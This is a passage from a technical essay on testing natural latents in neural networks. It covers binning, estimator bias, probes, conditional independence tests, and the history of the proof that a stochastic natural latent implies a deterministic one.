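Binning the latent lowers the redundancy errors or leaves them unchanged, because anyone who can work out a value can also work out its bin. If one bin covers every value, the latent is constant and its redundancy errors are zero. The mediation error can rise or fall, as two small examples show.

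In the first example, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and Λ is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Given Λ, X1 determines X2, so the mediation error is 1 bit. Each redundancy error is also 1 bit, because neither X1 nor X2 alone gives any information about Λ. If a single bin covers both values of Λ, all the errors fall to zero.

In the second example, both observables and Λ are copies of the same fair bit, so all the errors are zero. Putting both values of Λ into one bin leaves the redundancy errors at zero but raises the mediation error to 1 bit, because the binned Λ is constant and no longer accounts for the bit the observables share.

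A latent can contain both kinds of information. Suppose each observable consists of a shared bit and a private bit, and Λ records the shared bit and the XOR of the private bits. Its mediation error is 1 bit. Bins that keep only the shared bit reduce the error to zero, while bins that keep only the XOR raise it to 2 bits. Both binned latents have two equally likely values, so the number of bins doesn't determine whether the error rises or falls.

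Ehrlich and colleagues call information synergistic if it is available only from several neurons together, as with the XOR. They measured how many neurons an observer needs to see at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. In their low-precision image classifiers, this number fell during training and from one hidden layer to the next. Label information thus became easier to read from small groups of neurons, but it wasn't necessarily redundant, since redundancy would require every group to contain it.

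A rise in the mediation error after binning isn't evidence that the original latent fails to mediate. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) warns that standard tests can reach a false conclusion about conditional independence when only a discretized version of a variable is available. In the second example, a test of the binned latent alone would show that it fails to mediate, although the original bit mediates perfectly.

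### One shared variable at different bin widths

Binning a continuous latent creates a trade-off between mediation error and deterministic redundancy error. Let S be a continuous quantity spread evenly over a range much longer than a bin. Each observable is S plus its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. S mediates exactly, but its deterministic redundancy error is infinite. The tester therefore divides the range of S into bins of width Δ and uses the number of the bin containing S as the latent Λ. The observables remain unbinned.

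X1 locates S to within about τ, so it leaves the bin in doubt only near an edge. If X1 lies a distance uτ from an edge, the probability that S is on the other side is Φ(−u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Write h₂(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. There is one edge for every length Δ, so the average uncertainty is

H(Λ|X1) ≈ (τ/Δ) · ∫ h₂(Φ(u)) du ≈ 2.61·τ/Δ.

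This is 0.03 bits at Δ = 100τ and 0.26 bits at Δ = 10τ.

For the mediation error, start with someone who knows only the bin. X1 is spread roughly evenly over a length Δ, so its differential entropy is about log2 Δ. If they also learn X2, the remaining uncertainty about X1 comes from the two noises, which together have a standard deviation of √2·τ and a differential entropy of ½·log2(4πeτ²), or log2 τ + 2.55. The mediation error is the difference:

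I(X1;X2|Λ) ≈ log2(Δ/τ) − 2.55.

This gives 4.1 bits at Δ = 100τ and 0.8 bits at Δ = 10τ. The approximation ignores the edges, where noise moves the observables out of the bin. The edges raise the entropy of each observable by 2.61·τ/Δ and their joint entropy by 1.84·τ/Δ, so they add (2 × 2.61 − 1.84)·τ/Δ ≈ 3.37·τ/Δ to the mediation error. This hardly changes the value at Δ = 100τ but raises the value at Δ = 10τ to 1.1 bits. The table includes this correction and gives all errors in bits.

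| Bin width Δ | Redundancy error for each observable | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000τ | 0.003 | 7.4 |
| 100τ | 0.03 | 4.1 |
| 10τ | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| 5τ | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 2τ | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.1τ | 5.4 | Below 0.001 |

A tester who used only bins of 100τ would conclude that the latent is redundant but mediates badly, while one who used only bins of 2τ would conclude that it mediates well but isn't redundant. If the test allowed up to 1 bit for each error, the latent would pass at 5τ and fail at both 2τ and 10τ. S and the observables are the same in all these cases, so the result of a test at a single bin width may reflect only the choice of width. No width brings both errors below about 0.49 bits.

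Binning the observables as well can hide the problem. If the tester puts S, X1 and X2 on the same grid of width 100τ, the three bin numbers nearly always agree. The redundancy errors are then about 0.08 bits, and the mediation error falls from 4.1 bits to about 0.01. The latent looks almost perfectly natural because binning has removed nearly everything the latent did not explain.

*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, another post on the theory, finds that such a trade-off arises at entropies between that of the largest exactly redundant latent and that of the smallest exact mediator. When an exact natural latent exists, it is both, so the two entropies are equal and there is no trade-off. In the example with S, the lower entropy is zero because Gaussian noise leaves only constants exactly redundant. The upper entropy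 is at least I(X1;X2) because a mediator must carry all the information the observables share.

### Refining the bins

A refinement check repeats a measurement with narrower bins to see whether the errors settle. It works best when the latent is a fixed discrete variable and only the observables are binned. If each step splits every bin in two, the true mediation error can only rise and the true redundancy errors can only fall, and all of them approach their values for the unbinned observables.

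In the earlier example, each observable copies a fair bit, written as +1 or −1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With two bins that meet at zero, the redundancy error is 0.63 bits. Adding edges at −1 and +1 reduces it to 0.55 bits, and still narrower bins bring it towards the unbinned value of 0.51 bits. If the values settle like this, an experimenter can report a property of the observables rather than of the bins.

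The check has to continue until the estimates settle. Lorenzen and colleagues measured the unrounded tanh network with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The estimated information rose each time, but the two phases remained visible in the layers they could still tell apart. Someone who stopped at 256 bins might have concluded that the phases were real, but with narrow enough bins the curves flatten at 12 bits.

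A finite sample can also make the measurements level off at incorrect values as the bins narrow. Once every sample falls in a different combination of bins, narrowing the bins further has no effect. The analysis of ReLU networks therefore reports the ratio of occupied combinations to samples. When this ratio is close to 1, a plateau shows only that there are too few samples for narrower bins to change the result.

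In some cases the errors shouldn't converge as the bins narrow. Two layers of a noiseless tanh network with continuous inputs have infinite mutual information, so a label's mediation error keeps rising, just as it does when noise shrinks. Halving the bin width adds about 1 bit for every continuous quantity that the label leaves unexplained.

Each new bin width for the latent defines a new latent. In the example with S, once the bins are much narrower than τ, halving their width adds 1 bit to the deterministic redundancy error each time, while the mediation error approaches zero. The stochastic redundancy error levels off at half a bit, the amount a second noisy measurement always adds. A tester should therefore fix the latent's bins before refining those of the observables.

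If the latent's values form separate clusters, a range of bin widths may give the same discrete latent. But an edge can still cut through a cluster by chance and create a distinction that can't be inferred from either observable. Shifting every edge by half a bin width shows whether the errors depend on where the edges fall.

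## What a finite sample can confirm or refute

Even with well-chosen bins, chance patterns in a finite sample can look like dependence. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so the true mediation error is zero. In a sample, some combinations of values occur slightly more often than independence predicts, and others slightly less often. A plug-in estimate counts these deviations as shared information. Since the estimate can't be negative, it is too high on average.

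### The bias of plug-in estimates

Chance also makes observed frequencies more uneven, on average, than the true probabilities, so plug-in estimates of entropy are too low. For a variable with r values and n samples, the average shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Mutual information is H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1,X2), so *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives its bias by combining three of these shortfalls. If the observables have K1 and K2 possible values, the estimate is too high by about

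(−(K1 − 1) − (K2 − 1) + (K1K2 − 1)) / (2n) = (K1 − 1)(K2 − 1) / (2n).

A latent with K values divides N samples into K groups. A group with a tenth of the samples has ten times the bias but only a tenth of the weight in the average, so every group contributes equally. The estimated mediation error is therefore too high by about

K(K1 − 1)(K2 − 1) / (2N) nats.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves this formula for work on fairness, where the same quantity measures how much a model's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute given the true outcome. The proof assumes that samples are independent and that every combination of values has positive probability. The formula is accurate only when N is large.

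With 10 latent values, 30 bins for each observable and 100,000 samples, the plug-in estimate of the mediation error is too high by 0.042 nats, or about 0.06 bits. By the same reasoning, the plug-in estimate of the redundancy error H(Λ|X1) is too low by about K1(K − 1)/(2N) nats, which is 0.002 bits here. Plug-in estimates therefore make a latent look more redundant and worse at mediating than it is.

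The formula works in this example because the 100,000 samples fall into only 9,000 cells, one for each combination of values. If each observable is instead a pair of neurons with 30 bins each, it has 900 possible values, and there are 8.1 million cells. The formula then gives a bias of 58 bits, which is impossible because a variable with 900 values can share at most 9.8 bits. If all combinations are equally likely, the estimate is about 6.2 bits. Each latent value has 10,000 samples, enough to estimate the entropy of each observable at 9.75 bits, close to the true 9.8. But nearly every sample is alone in its cell, so the estimated joint entropy is only about log2 10,000, or 13.3 bits, when the true value is 19.6. Subtracting the formula's 58 bits from the 6.2-bit estimate would give about −52 bits.

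More sophisticated corrections don't solve the problem. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* compares plug-in estimates of label information with four corrected versions, grouped by the ratio of occupied cells to samples. Below a ratio of 0.05, the standard correction, which subtracts the bias formula, changed the estimates by only 0.11 bits on average. Above 0.3, it subtracted 3.7 bits on average and often produced negative values. Above 0.9, the other three corrections had almost no effect, leaving the estimates within 0.07 bits of the label's full entropy. The bias couldn't be detected from the spread between training runs either, because the spread fell from 0.15 bits at the lowest ratios to 0.002 bits at the highest, where the estimates were most biased.

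### Confirming redundancy with a probe

For a discrete latent, a tester can measure redundancy without binning the activations. They train a probe to predict Λ from Xi, then calculate its cross-entropy on held-out examples. This is the average of −log2 q(Λ|Xi), where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. If p is the true distribution, the expected cross-entropy is

H(Λ|Xi) + average of D( p(Λ|Xi) ‖ q(Λ|Xi) ).

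KL divergence can't be negative, so any probe's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the deterministic redundancy error, up to sampling error. A better probe tightens the bound, but even a poor one gives a valid bound, however many neurons Xi contains. The cross-entropy must be measured on held-out examples because a flexible probe can memorize its training data and reach a cross-entropy near zero even on random labels.

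The sampling error is easy to control. If the tester mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the probe's predictions, so that no value gets a probability below 1/1,024, each example scores between 0 and 10 bits. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded scores can stray from its expected value. By this inequality, 100,000 independent examples are enough to say with 99 percent confidence that the redundancy error is at most 0.05 bits above the measured cross-entropy.

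If a tester knows only the probe's accuracy, Fano's inequality still gives a bound. Suppose the latent has eight classes and the probe is right 99 percent of the time. For someone who sees the probe's guess, the question of whether it is right carries at most h₂(0.01) = 0.08 bits. In the 1 percent of cases where the guess is wrong, seven classes remain, which adds at most 0.01 × log2 7 = 0.03 bits. Therefore

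H(Λ|Xi) ≤ 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 bits.

Rare mistakes are expensive in this bound. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take an accuracy of about 99.93 percent.

A failed probe does not refute redundancy, because a better probe may exist. Suppose Λ is the XOR of two neurons that are each on or off at random. The best linear probe, trained by logistic regression, has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, which is no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear probe can get close to zero. To refute redundancy, a tester must show that every possible probe would fail, which requires some knowledge of the distribution. For example, no probe can get below 0.51 bits in the earlier case of a fair bit with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.

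The probe's upper bound also applies to the stochastic redundancy error, which is never larger than the deterministic one. But the bound is of little use for a latent with randomness of its own, because that latent's deterministic error is large. The tester would then need the difference H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2), and could estimate each entropy with a probe. Each estimate is an upper bound, but McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the difference between two such bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

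### Refuting mediation

If X1 helps predict X2 even when the latent Λ is known, this counts against mediation. Suppose Λ is the digit in an image, and a tester records whether one neuron in X2 is above its median for that digit. This feature has 1 bit of entropy given the digit. If a probe that sees X1 and the digit predicts the feature with 80 percent accuracy, at most h₂(0.2) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. Given the digit, X1 and X2 therefore share at least 0.28 bits of information, so the mediation error is at least 0.28 bits.

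The bound behind Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem gives another way to refute mediation. Rearranged for a second latent Λ′, it reads

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≥ H(Λ′|Λ) − H(Λ′|X1) − H(Λ′|X2).

Let Λ′ indicate whether the digit has thick strokes, and suppose half the images of each digit have them. Knowing the digit then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about thickness. If probes can read the thickness from each observable with 99 percent accuracy, both redundancy errors are at most 0.08 bits, and the mediation error of the digit is at least 0.84 bits.

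Failing to find dependence doesn't confirm mediation. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared exactly 4 bits. When the shared information came from 10 hidden dimensions, a neural estimator found it with a few hundred samples. When it was spread over 500 hidden dimensions, each dimension contributed only 0.008 bits, and the estimate stayed far below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. If two observables shared information spread this thinly within each latent value, a tester could easily mistake a poor mediator for a good one.

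| Condition, for a discrete latent | Evidence that the error is small | Evidence that the error is large |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic redundancy | One accurate probe | Requires knowledge of the distribution |
| Mediation | Requires knowledge of the distribution | Any dependence found within the latent's values |

This asymmetry limits what a test can establish about concepts shared between minds. The theorem's guarantee that two latents match requires both kinds of error to be small, but without further assumptions a tester can generally confirm only that the redundancy errors are small.

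### A ceiling on guaranteed information

McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit on lower bounds for mutual information. Their result covers any procedure that takes N independent samples and returns a number with at least a 99 percent chance of not exceeding the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, with at least 96 percent probability. This limit is about 40 bits for 100,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

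The proof replaces the true distribution with a substitute that keeps the most common values but spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones, proportional to N². Under either distribution, a sample of size N would hardly ever contain the same rare value twice, so the two can't be told apart by the pattern of repeats. The substitute's mutual information can't exceed its entropy, which is at most the logarithm of its number of values. A lower bound that holds for every distribution must hold for the substitute too, so it is subject to the same limit. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends this limit to a wider family of measures that replace the logarithm with other functions.

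The limit also applies to the mediation error, because that error is ordinary mutual information when the latent is constant. It hardly affects refuting mediation, since a guarantee that the error is at least 1 bit is usually enough. But it does rule out some comparisons between large errors. If an estimated mediation error falls from 300 to 200 bits during training, no distribution-free method could guarantee from a million samples that the error was ever above 47 bits.

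### Why continuous latents need assumptions

For a continuous latent, even a detected dependence may not refute mediation. A statistical test assumes that mediation holds and rejects this hypothesis if the observables look too dependent given Λ. The tester usually wants to reject a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, show that a test that meets this limit in every case where mediation holds will also reject mediation at most 5 percent of the time when it is false.

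Their theorem assumes that the samples are independent, that the joint distribution of X1, X2 and Λ has a density, and that the test rejects at most 5 percent of the time for every such distribution in which mediation holds. Then the test also rejects at most 5 percent of the time for every such distribution in which mediation fails, so it detects failures no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty. This remains true if the variables are bounded or the observables are discrete, as long as Λ is continuous.

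A continuous latent can carry information in digits far past the decimal point. For any distribution in which mediation fails, there is another that is almost the same but in which those digits of Λ encode X1. The exact value of Λ then determines X1, so X2 can't add any information about X1, and mediation holds. A test that rejected mediation for the first distribution would also reject it for the second, where it is true.

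In a noiseless network, the exact value of almost any direction identifies an input from a finite list. If a tester conditions on a rounded "sentiment direction" and finds that two parts of the input are still dependent, the rounded latent fails to mediate between them. The exact latent still mediates, because its value determines the whole input.

The theorem also affects stochastic redundancy, even for a discrete latent, because I(Λ;X2|X1) is zero when Λ and X2 are independent given X1, and X1 is usually a vector of continuous activations. Deterministic redundancy avoids this problem because a probe can directly confirm that it holds.

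Many practical tests offer a weaker guarantee, that for each distribution the rate of false rejections settles at 5 percent or less as the sample grows. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that no test with this guarantee can eventually detect every dependence. But some can detect every dependence above a chosen size, by a suitable measure, if the sample is large enough. Nobody can know in advance how large a sample is needed, and at any given sample size the rate of false rejections may still be far above 5 percent.

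Further assumptions make testing possible. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces the difficulty to estimating how the observables depend on the latent. A tester who knows this relationship, perhaps because they generated the data, can detect dependence with a valid test. Shah and Peters propose predicting X1 and X2 separately from Λ and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. Their test is valid when both predictions improve fast enough with more data, but it misses dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

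Another approach assumes that similar latent values give similar distributions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shuffles observations among samples with nearby latent values. A 2026 paper with the same main title lets the data determine the bins and bounds the extra false rejections in terms of how smoothly the distributions change with the latent value. The exact activations of a noiseless network can badly violate the similarity assumption, because digits far past the decimal point affect the distributions.

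### Testing a discrete latent by shuffling

If Λ has only a few values, a tester can avoid Shah and Peters's theorem by testing independence separately within each value. They calculate any measure of dependence between X1 and X2, then shuffle the X2 values among samples with the same Λ and calculate it again. If mediation holds, the original and shuffled pairings are equally likely, so if the tester shuffles 999 times, the probability that the original result is higher than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000.

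This guarantee holds for any sample size, any number of neurons and any measure of dependence, however biased. In the example with 10 latent values and 30 bins per observable, the estimated mediation error of the shuffled datasets would average about 0.06 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. An estimate of 0.07 bits from the original data would therefore be strong evidence of dependence, even though most of that estimate would be bias. With 900 values per observable, the shuffled estimates would be around 6.2 bits, so the tester wouldn't mistake an estimate of 6.2 bits for a real failure of mediation.

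The samples have to be independent. Activations at neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so a tester should take one position from each document or shuffle in a way that preserves the relationship between positions.

With enough samples, almost any real latent will fail an exact test, because some tiny dependence nearly always remains. A more useful test distinguishes a mediation error of zero from one of at least ε. If both observables are discrete, a tester can then also confirm that the error is below ε. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) gives the first general method that needs fewer samples than there are cells, for a different measure of dependence. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, study the mediation error itself. For a latent with K values and observables with d values each, their test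 needs about

d·K^(3/4) / ε

samples, with ε in nats, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors and assuming that K is not much larger than d. For K = 10, d = 30 and ε = 0.01, this is about 17,000. Adding one neuron with 30 bins to each observable multiplies d, and therefore the requirement, by 30. At ten neurons per observable it exceeds 10¹⁷.

*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives upper and lower limits for variables with finitely many values, which helps when a single estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. However, binning the observables can lower the mediation error but not raise it, so an upper limit for binned activations doesn't apply to the original ones.

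### How the estimators compare

Most estimators of mutual information avoid bins, but few give a guarantee in either direction. Nearest-neighbour estimators such as KSG compare distances between samples. Variational estimators such as MINE and NWJ train a network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs (x1, x2) from shuffled ones. InfoNCE, a contrastive estimator, trains a critic to pick each sample's true partner from a batch. Generative estimators such as MINDE learn a model of the data.

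| Estimator | Bound on mutual information | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | None | Too high when cells outnumber samples |
| KSG | None | Fails with many dimensions or identical samples |
| NWJ | Lower bound on average, on held-out data | Often far too low |
| MINE | Not a strict lower bound in a finite sample | Varies widely between measurements |
| InfoNCE | Lower bound on average, on held-out data | Cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size |
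| Generative models | None, unless the model's error is known | Can be far too high |

Abdelaleem and colleagues observed the ceiling of InfoNCE with batches of 128, where the estimate levelled off near 7 bits although the true value was 8. They also show that getting a lower bound and getting an accurate estimate can be different goals. Their recommended procedure stops training when the held-out estimate peaks, but reports the estimate from the training data at that point. This estimate is often closer to the truth, but it is no longer a lower bound.

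In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested seven estimators on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every setting. In one test, pairs of MNIST images shared only their digit, so the true value was 3.3 bits. MINE was off by 0.6 bits, NWJ by 2.0 and a version of MINDE by 0.7, while KSG and InfoNCE exceeded the time limit. For CIFAR-10 photographs that a trained network had summarized in 16 numbers, KSG and the three critic-based methods were all within 0.05 bits of the true value. Another version of MINDE was off by nearly 6 bits on the same data when the true value was zero. An estimate without a guarantee therefore can't refute mediation by itself, although a tester could still use it to measure dependence in a shuffling test.

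The shape of the activations' distribution can also change an estimate, even when the information stays the same. In 64 dimensions, one version of MINDE recovered about 78 percent of the information shared by normally distributed variables. When Foresti and colleagues transformed each variable to have a uniform distribution, which preserves all the information, the same version recovered only 39 percent. If training reshapes activations in this way, it can produce a trend that is purely an estimation artifact.

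ReLU networks cause a different problem for KSG, because they often map many inputs to exactly the same activations. In five networks in the analysis of ReLU nets, between 23 and 78 percent of the test examples had identical activations in the last hidden layer. KSG measured almost no information about the label in these networks, and its raw estimates were as low as −3 bits. Two other methods measured 0.2 to 0.9 bits.

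These benchmarks measure ordinary mutual information. For a discrete latent, a tester can run the same estimators separately on the samples for each latent value and average the results, but each group has fewer samples. A continuous latent is harder because its exact values rarely repeat. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) follows a common practice of compressing high-dimensional variables before using a conditional version of InfoNCE. Compressing the observables separately cannot add dependence, so the result is still a lower bound on the mediation error. Compressing the latent can invalidate the bound, because a coarser latent may leave more of the dependence unexplained.

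The mediation error also equals I(X1;X2,Λ) − I(X1;Λ), so one can estimate each term separately. But even if both estimates are lower bounds, their difference is not a bound and can be negative.

### Bounding the mediation error from above

**Known noise** gives the most direct upper bound. Suppose a researcher records X1 and X2, and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every neuron in each recording, giving Y1 and Y2. The mediation error of the noisy recordings is

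I(Y1;Y2|Λ) = h(Y1|Λ) − h(Y1|Y2,Λ).

The mediation error is the entropy of Y1 given Λ minus the entropy of Y1 given both Y2 and Λ. Y2 and Λ carry no information about the fresh noise in Y1, so the second entropy is at least the entropy of that noise, a value the researcher knows. The researcher can bound the first entropy from above by fitting any density to Y1 given Λ and calculating its cross-entropy on held-out data. Subtracting the noise entropy from this cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the mediation error, up to sampling error.

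With a normal distribution as the fitted density, the bound takes a simple form. If the activations of a neuron in X1 have variance v within each latent value, that neuron adds at most

½·log2(1 + v/σ²) bits.

For a noise level of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 within each latent value, the bound is 0.007 bits per neuron, or 0.07 bits for ten neurons. If the standard deviation is also 0.1, the bound rises to half a bit per neuron. The method therefore works well only when each latent value forms a cluster that is tight compared with the noise. It also bounds the error only for the noisy recordings, since the noise may hide dependence between the original activations. Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator also uses known noise and doesn't need tight clusters, but its guarantee required billions of samples for a small network.

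Accurate estimates need far fewer samples when two observables have low intrinsic dimension, meaning they depend on each other only through a few hidden dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues find that the number of samples needed then depends mainly on those dimensions, not on the number of neurons. They measured 4 bits shared between 500-dimensional vectors with as few as 256 samples. From 16,384 pairs of noisy MNIST images that shared only their digit, they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.

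The tester divides the data into more and more subsets, plots the estimates against the number of subsets and extrapolates to an infinite sample. If the points don't follow a straight line, the tester reports that the estimate failed. This check catches many errors due to sample size, but it can't rule out weak dependence spread over many further dimensions. An upper limit obtained this way is only as reliable as the assumption that there are few such dimensions.

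**A fitted density** bounds the error if the tester knows how well it fits. Suppose they fit a joint density q to X1 and X2 when the true density is p. They can calculate I_q, the average of log(q(X1,X2) / (q(X1)·q(X2))) over real data, using the densities of the individual observables that q implies. Foresti and colleagues cite a result that

|I(X1;X2) − I_q| ≤ D(p‖q).

Doing this within each latent value and averaging the results shows that the mediation error is at most I_q + D(p‖q). For example, if I_q is 0.02 bits and the KL divergence D(p‖q) is at most 0.03 bits, the mediation error is at most 0.05 bits.

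The difficulty is finding the KL divergence, which equals the cross-entropy of q minus the true entropy of the data. Held-out data give the cross-entropy, but bounding the divergence from above also requires a lower bound on the true entropy, and McAllester and Stratos's limit applies to such lower bounds too. Determining the size of the error therefore requires an assumption about the true distribution. For example, the error bound in *FMMI* (2025), which estimates mutual information with a flow-based generative model, depends on how well the model has learned the flow and how smooth the true distributions are. A tester can measure only the first with held-out data.

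## How small an error must be, and in which measure

Once a tester has trustworthy values for two latents' deterministic errors, the central theorem bounds how much uncertainty one latent leaves about the other. If one mind's latent has a mediation error of 0.1 bits and another mind's latent has a redundancy error of 0.05 bits for each of two observables, someone who knows the first latent has at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the second.

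Many tests, including the simple search for three variables that each mediate between the other two, would produce stochastic errors instead. The guarantee then also requires the two latents to be independent given the observables, which a tester may be unable to check.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted a proof that whenever the observables have a stochastic natural latent with small errors, they also have a deterministic one whose errors are only a few times larger. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for one.

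### Resampling and the failed proof

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, with a factor of 9. Its first step, from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, replaces the latent Λ with Λ′, drawn from P[Λ|X2]. Because the draw uses only X2, X1 adds no information about Λ′ once X2 is known, so one of the stochastic redundancy errors becomes exactly zero. The post claimed that the other error, I(Λ′;X2|X1), is at most nine times the larger of Λ's redundancy errors. Later steps adjusted Λ′ until no error could fall without another rising, then merged its values until the observables determined it exactly.

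When two distributions are very close, the KL divergence between them is nearly proportional to the square of their Hellinger distance. The factor of 9 came from adding three such distances, each at most √ε on a suitable scale, and squaring the total, since (3√ε)² = 9ε. To make all the errors tiny, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the latent with a blank value most of the time, which shrinks every error in the same proportion.

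Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw in October 2025 while trying to improve the bound. The geometric approximation needs the ratio between two probabilities to be near 1. Blanking the latent makes the probabilities small but doesn't bring their ratio any closer to 1. If an outcome is 100 times rarer under the second distribution than under the first, its contribution to the KL divergence is 2.2 times what the approximation gives, no matter how rare the outcome is under both. If it is a million times rarer, its contribution is 6.4 times what the approximation gives.

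Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had attributed them to numerical error. Gillen and Harwood, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report switching to arbitrary-precision arithmetic to make sure that their own counterexamples were real.

Two bits are enough to show the failure. Suppose that X1 and X2 are both 1 with a small probability c, only X2 is 1 with the same probability, and both are 0 otherwise. Let Λ be a copy of X1. Its only error is I(Λ;X1|X2), which equals 2c bits, because X2 is 1 with probability 2c and X1 then has one bit of uncertainty.

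After resampling, Λ′ is 0 whenever X2 is 0 and a coin flip whenever X2 is 1. The probability that Λ′ = 1 is about c/2 given only that X1 is 0, and 1/2 given also that X2 is 1. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, log2(1/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0. The new error is about (c/2)·(log2(1/c) + 0.44) bits.

| Probability c of each rare outcome | Error before resampling, in bits | Error after resampling, in bits | Ratio |
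|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.02 | 0.035 | 1.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻²³ | 20.0 |

The ratio passes 9 and keeps growing, so no constant factor can work for this step. The original claim assumed that every combination of values is possible, but giving the missing combination a negligible probability hardly changes the errors. The example doesn't refute the wider theorem, because Λ is a function of X1 and so is already a deterministic latent with a total error of 2c bits.

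### The repair with Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the unlimited logarithm by comparing each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U‖V) = ½·D(U‖M) + ½·D(V‖M), where M = (U + V)/2.

No outcome can be more than twice as likely under U or V as under their average M, so the JS divergence never exceeds 1 bit. If a fair coin decides whether a sample comes from U or V, the JS divergence is the information the sample gives about the coin flip. The square root of the JS divergence is a distance metric, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. KL divergence lacks this property.

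In October 2025 Lorell used this property to repair the resampling step. Each error was now the JS divergence between the true distribution and one that satisfies the condition exactly. Let ε1 and ε2 be the redundancy errors for observers who have seen X1 and X2, and ε_med the mediation error. Resampling from X1 makes the first error zero, and the others become at most

(2√ε1 + √ε2)² for redundancy and (2√ε1 + √ε_med)² for mediation.

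Both are at most five times the sum of the original errors. If every original error equals ε, each bound is 9ε, the same factor as in the failed claim. In the example with two rare outcomes, resampling lowers the JS error slightly, from about 0.62c to 0.56c.

This repaired only the resampling step. The later steps of the August 2025 proof still used KL divergence, and the theorem about translation also uses it.

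### One constant for all finite observables

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, developed with AI models over about a month and verified by the proof checker Lean. It shows that a single constant C works for every pair of observables with finitely many values. For any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observables such that

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · ( I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ).

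The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket on the right is the total stochastic error of Λ. C doesn't depend on how many values the observables have, so the theorem applies even to layers with a huge number of binned states. Another researcher had independently formalized the same conjecture, and the proof also settled that version. This is good evidence that Lean checked the intended statement.

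The first proof gave C = 1771. Follow-up proofs reduced it to 698 and then to 96. Another follow-up covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

C can't be 1, because randomness sometimes makes a latent better. For example, if X1 is a fair bit and X2 differs from it 10 percent of the time, their mutual information is 0.531 bits, which is the total error of a constant latent. A copy of X1 has a total error of 0.469 bits, the uncertainty that X2 leaves about X1. No deterministic latent has a smaller total error. The four possible pairs of values form a ring in which neighbors share either their X1 value or their X2 value. A latent that isn't constant must change value at least twice around the ring, and each change adds 0.469/2 bits of redundancy error.

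*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* describes a stochastic latent for the same pair, a hidden fair bit from which X1 and X2 each differ independently about 5 percent of the time. This latent mediates exactly and carries 0.873 bits about the pair. Its redundancy errors add up to the difference between those 0.873 bits and the 0.531 bits that X1 and X2 share, which is 0.342 bits. The best deterministic latent has 1.37 times that error.

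Numerical searches found worse cases. Gillen and Harwood came close to proving that the ratio never exceeds about 1.82 for two fair bits, and found nothing higher when they varied the probabilities or used three-valued observables. But a machine-checked proof from August 2026 shows that the constant C is at least 1.948. Lorell hopes to get C down to between 2 and 5.

### The precision a test needs

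The constant determines how accurate a measurement has to be. The table gives the total stochastic error that would guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits or 1 bit.

| Constant C | Needed for a deterministic total of 0.1 bits | Needed for a deterministic total of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 (first proof) | 0.00006 | 0.0006 |
| 698 | 0.00014 | 0.0014 |
| 96 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
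| 9 (the failed claim of 2025) | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 2 (close to the lower bound) | 0.05 | 0.5 |

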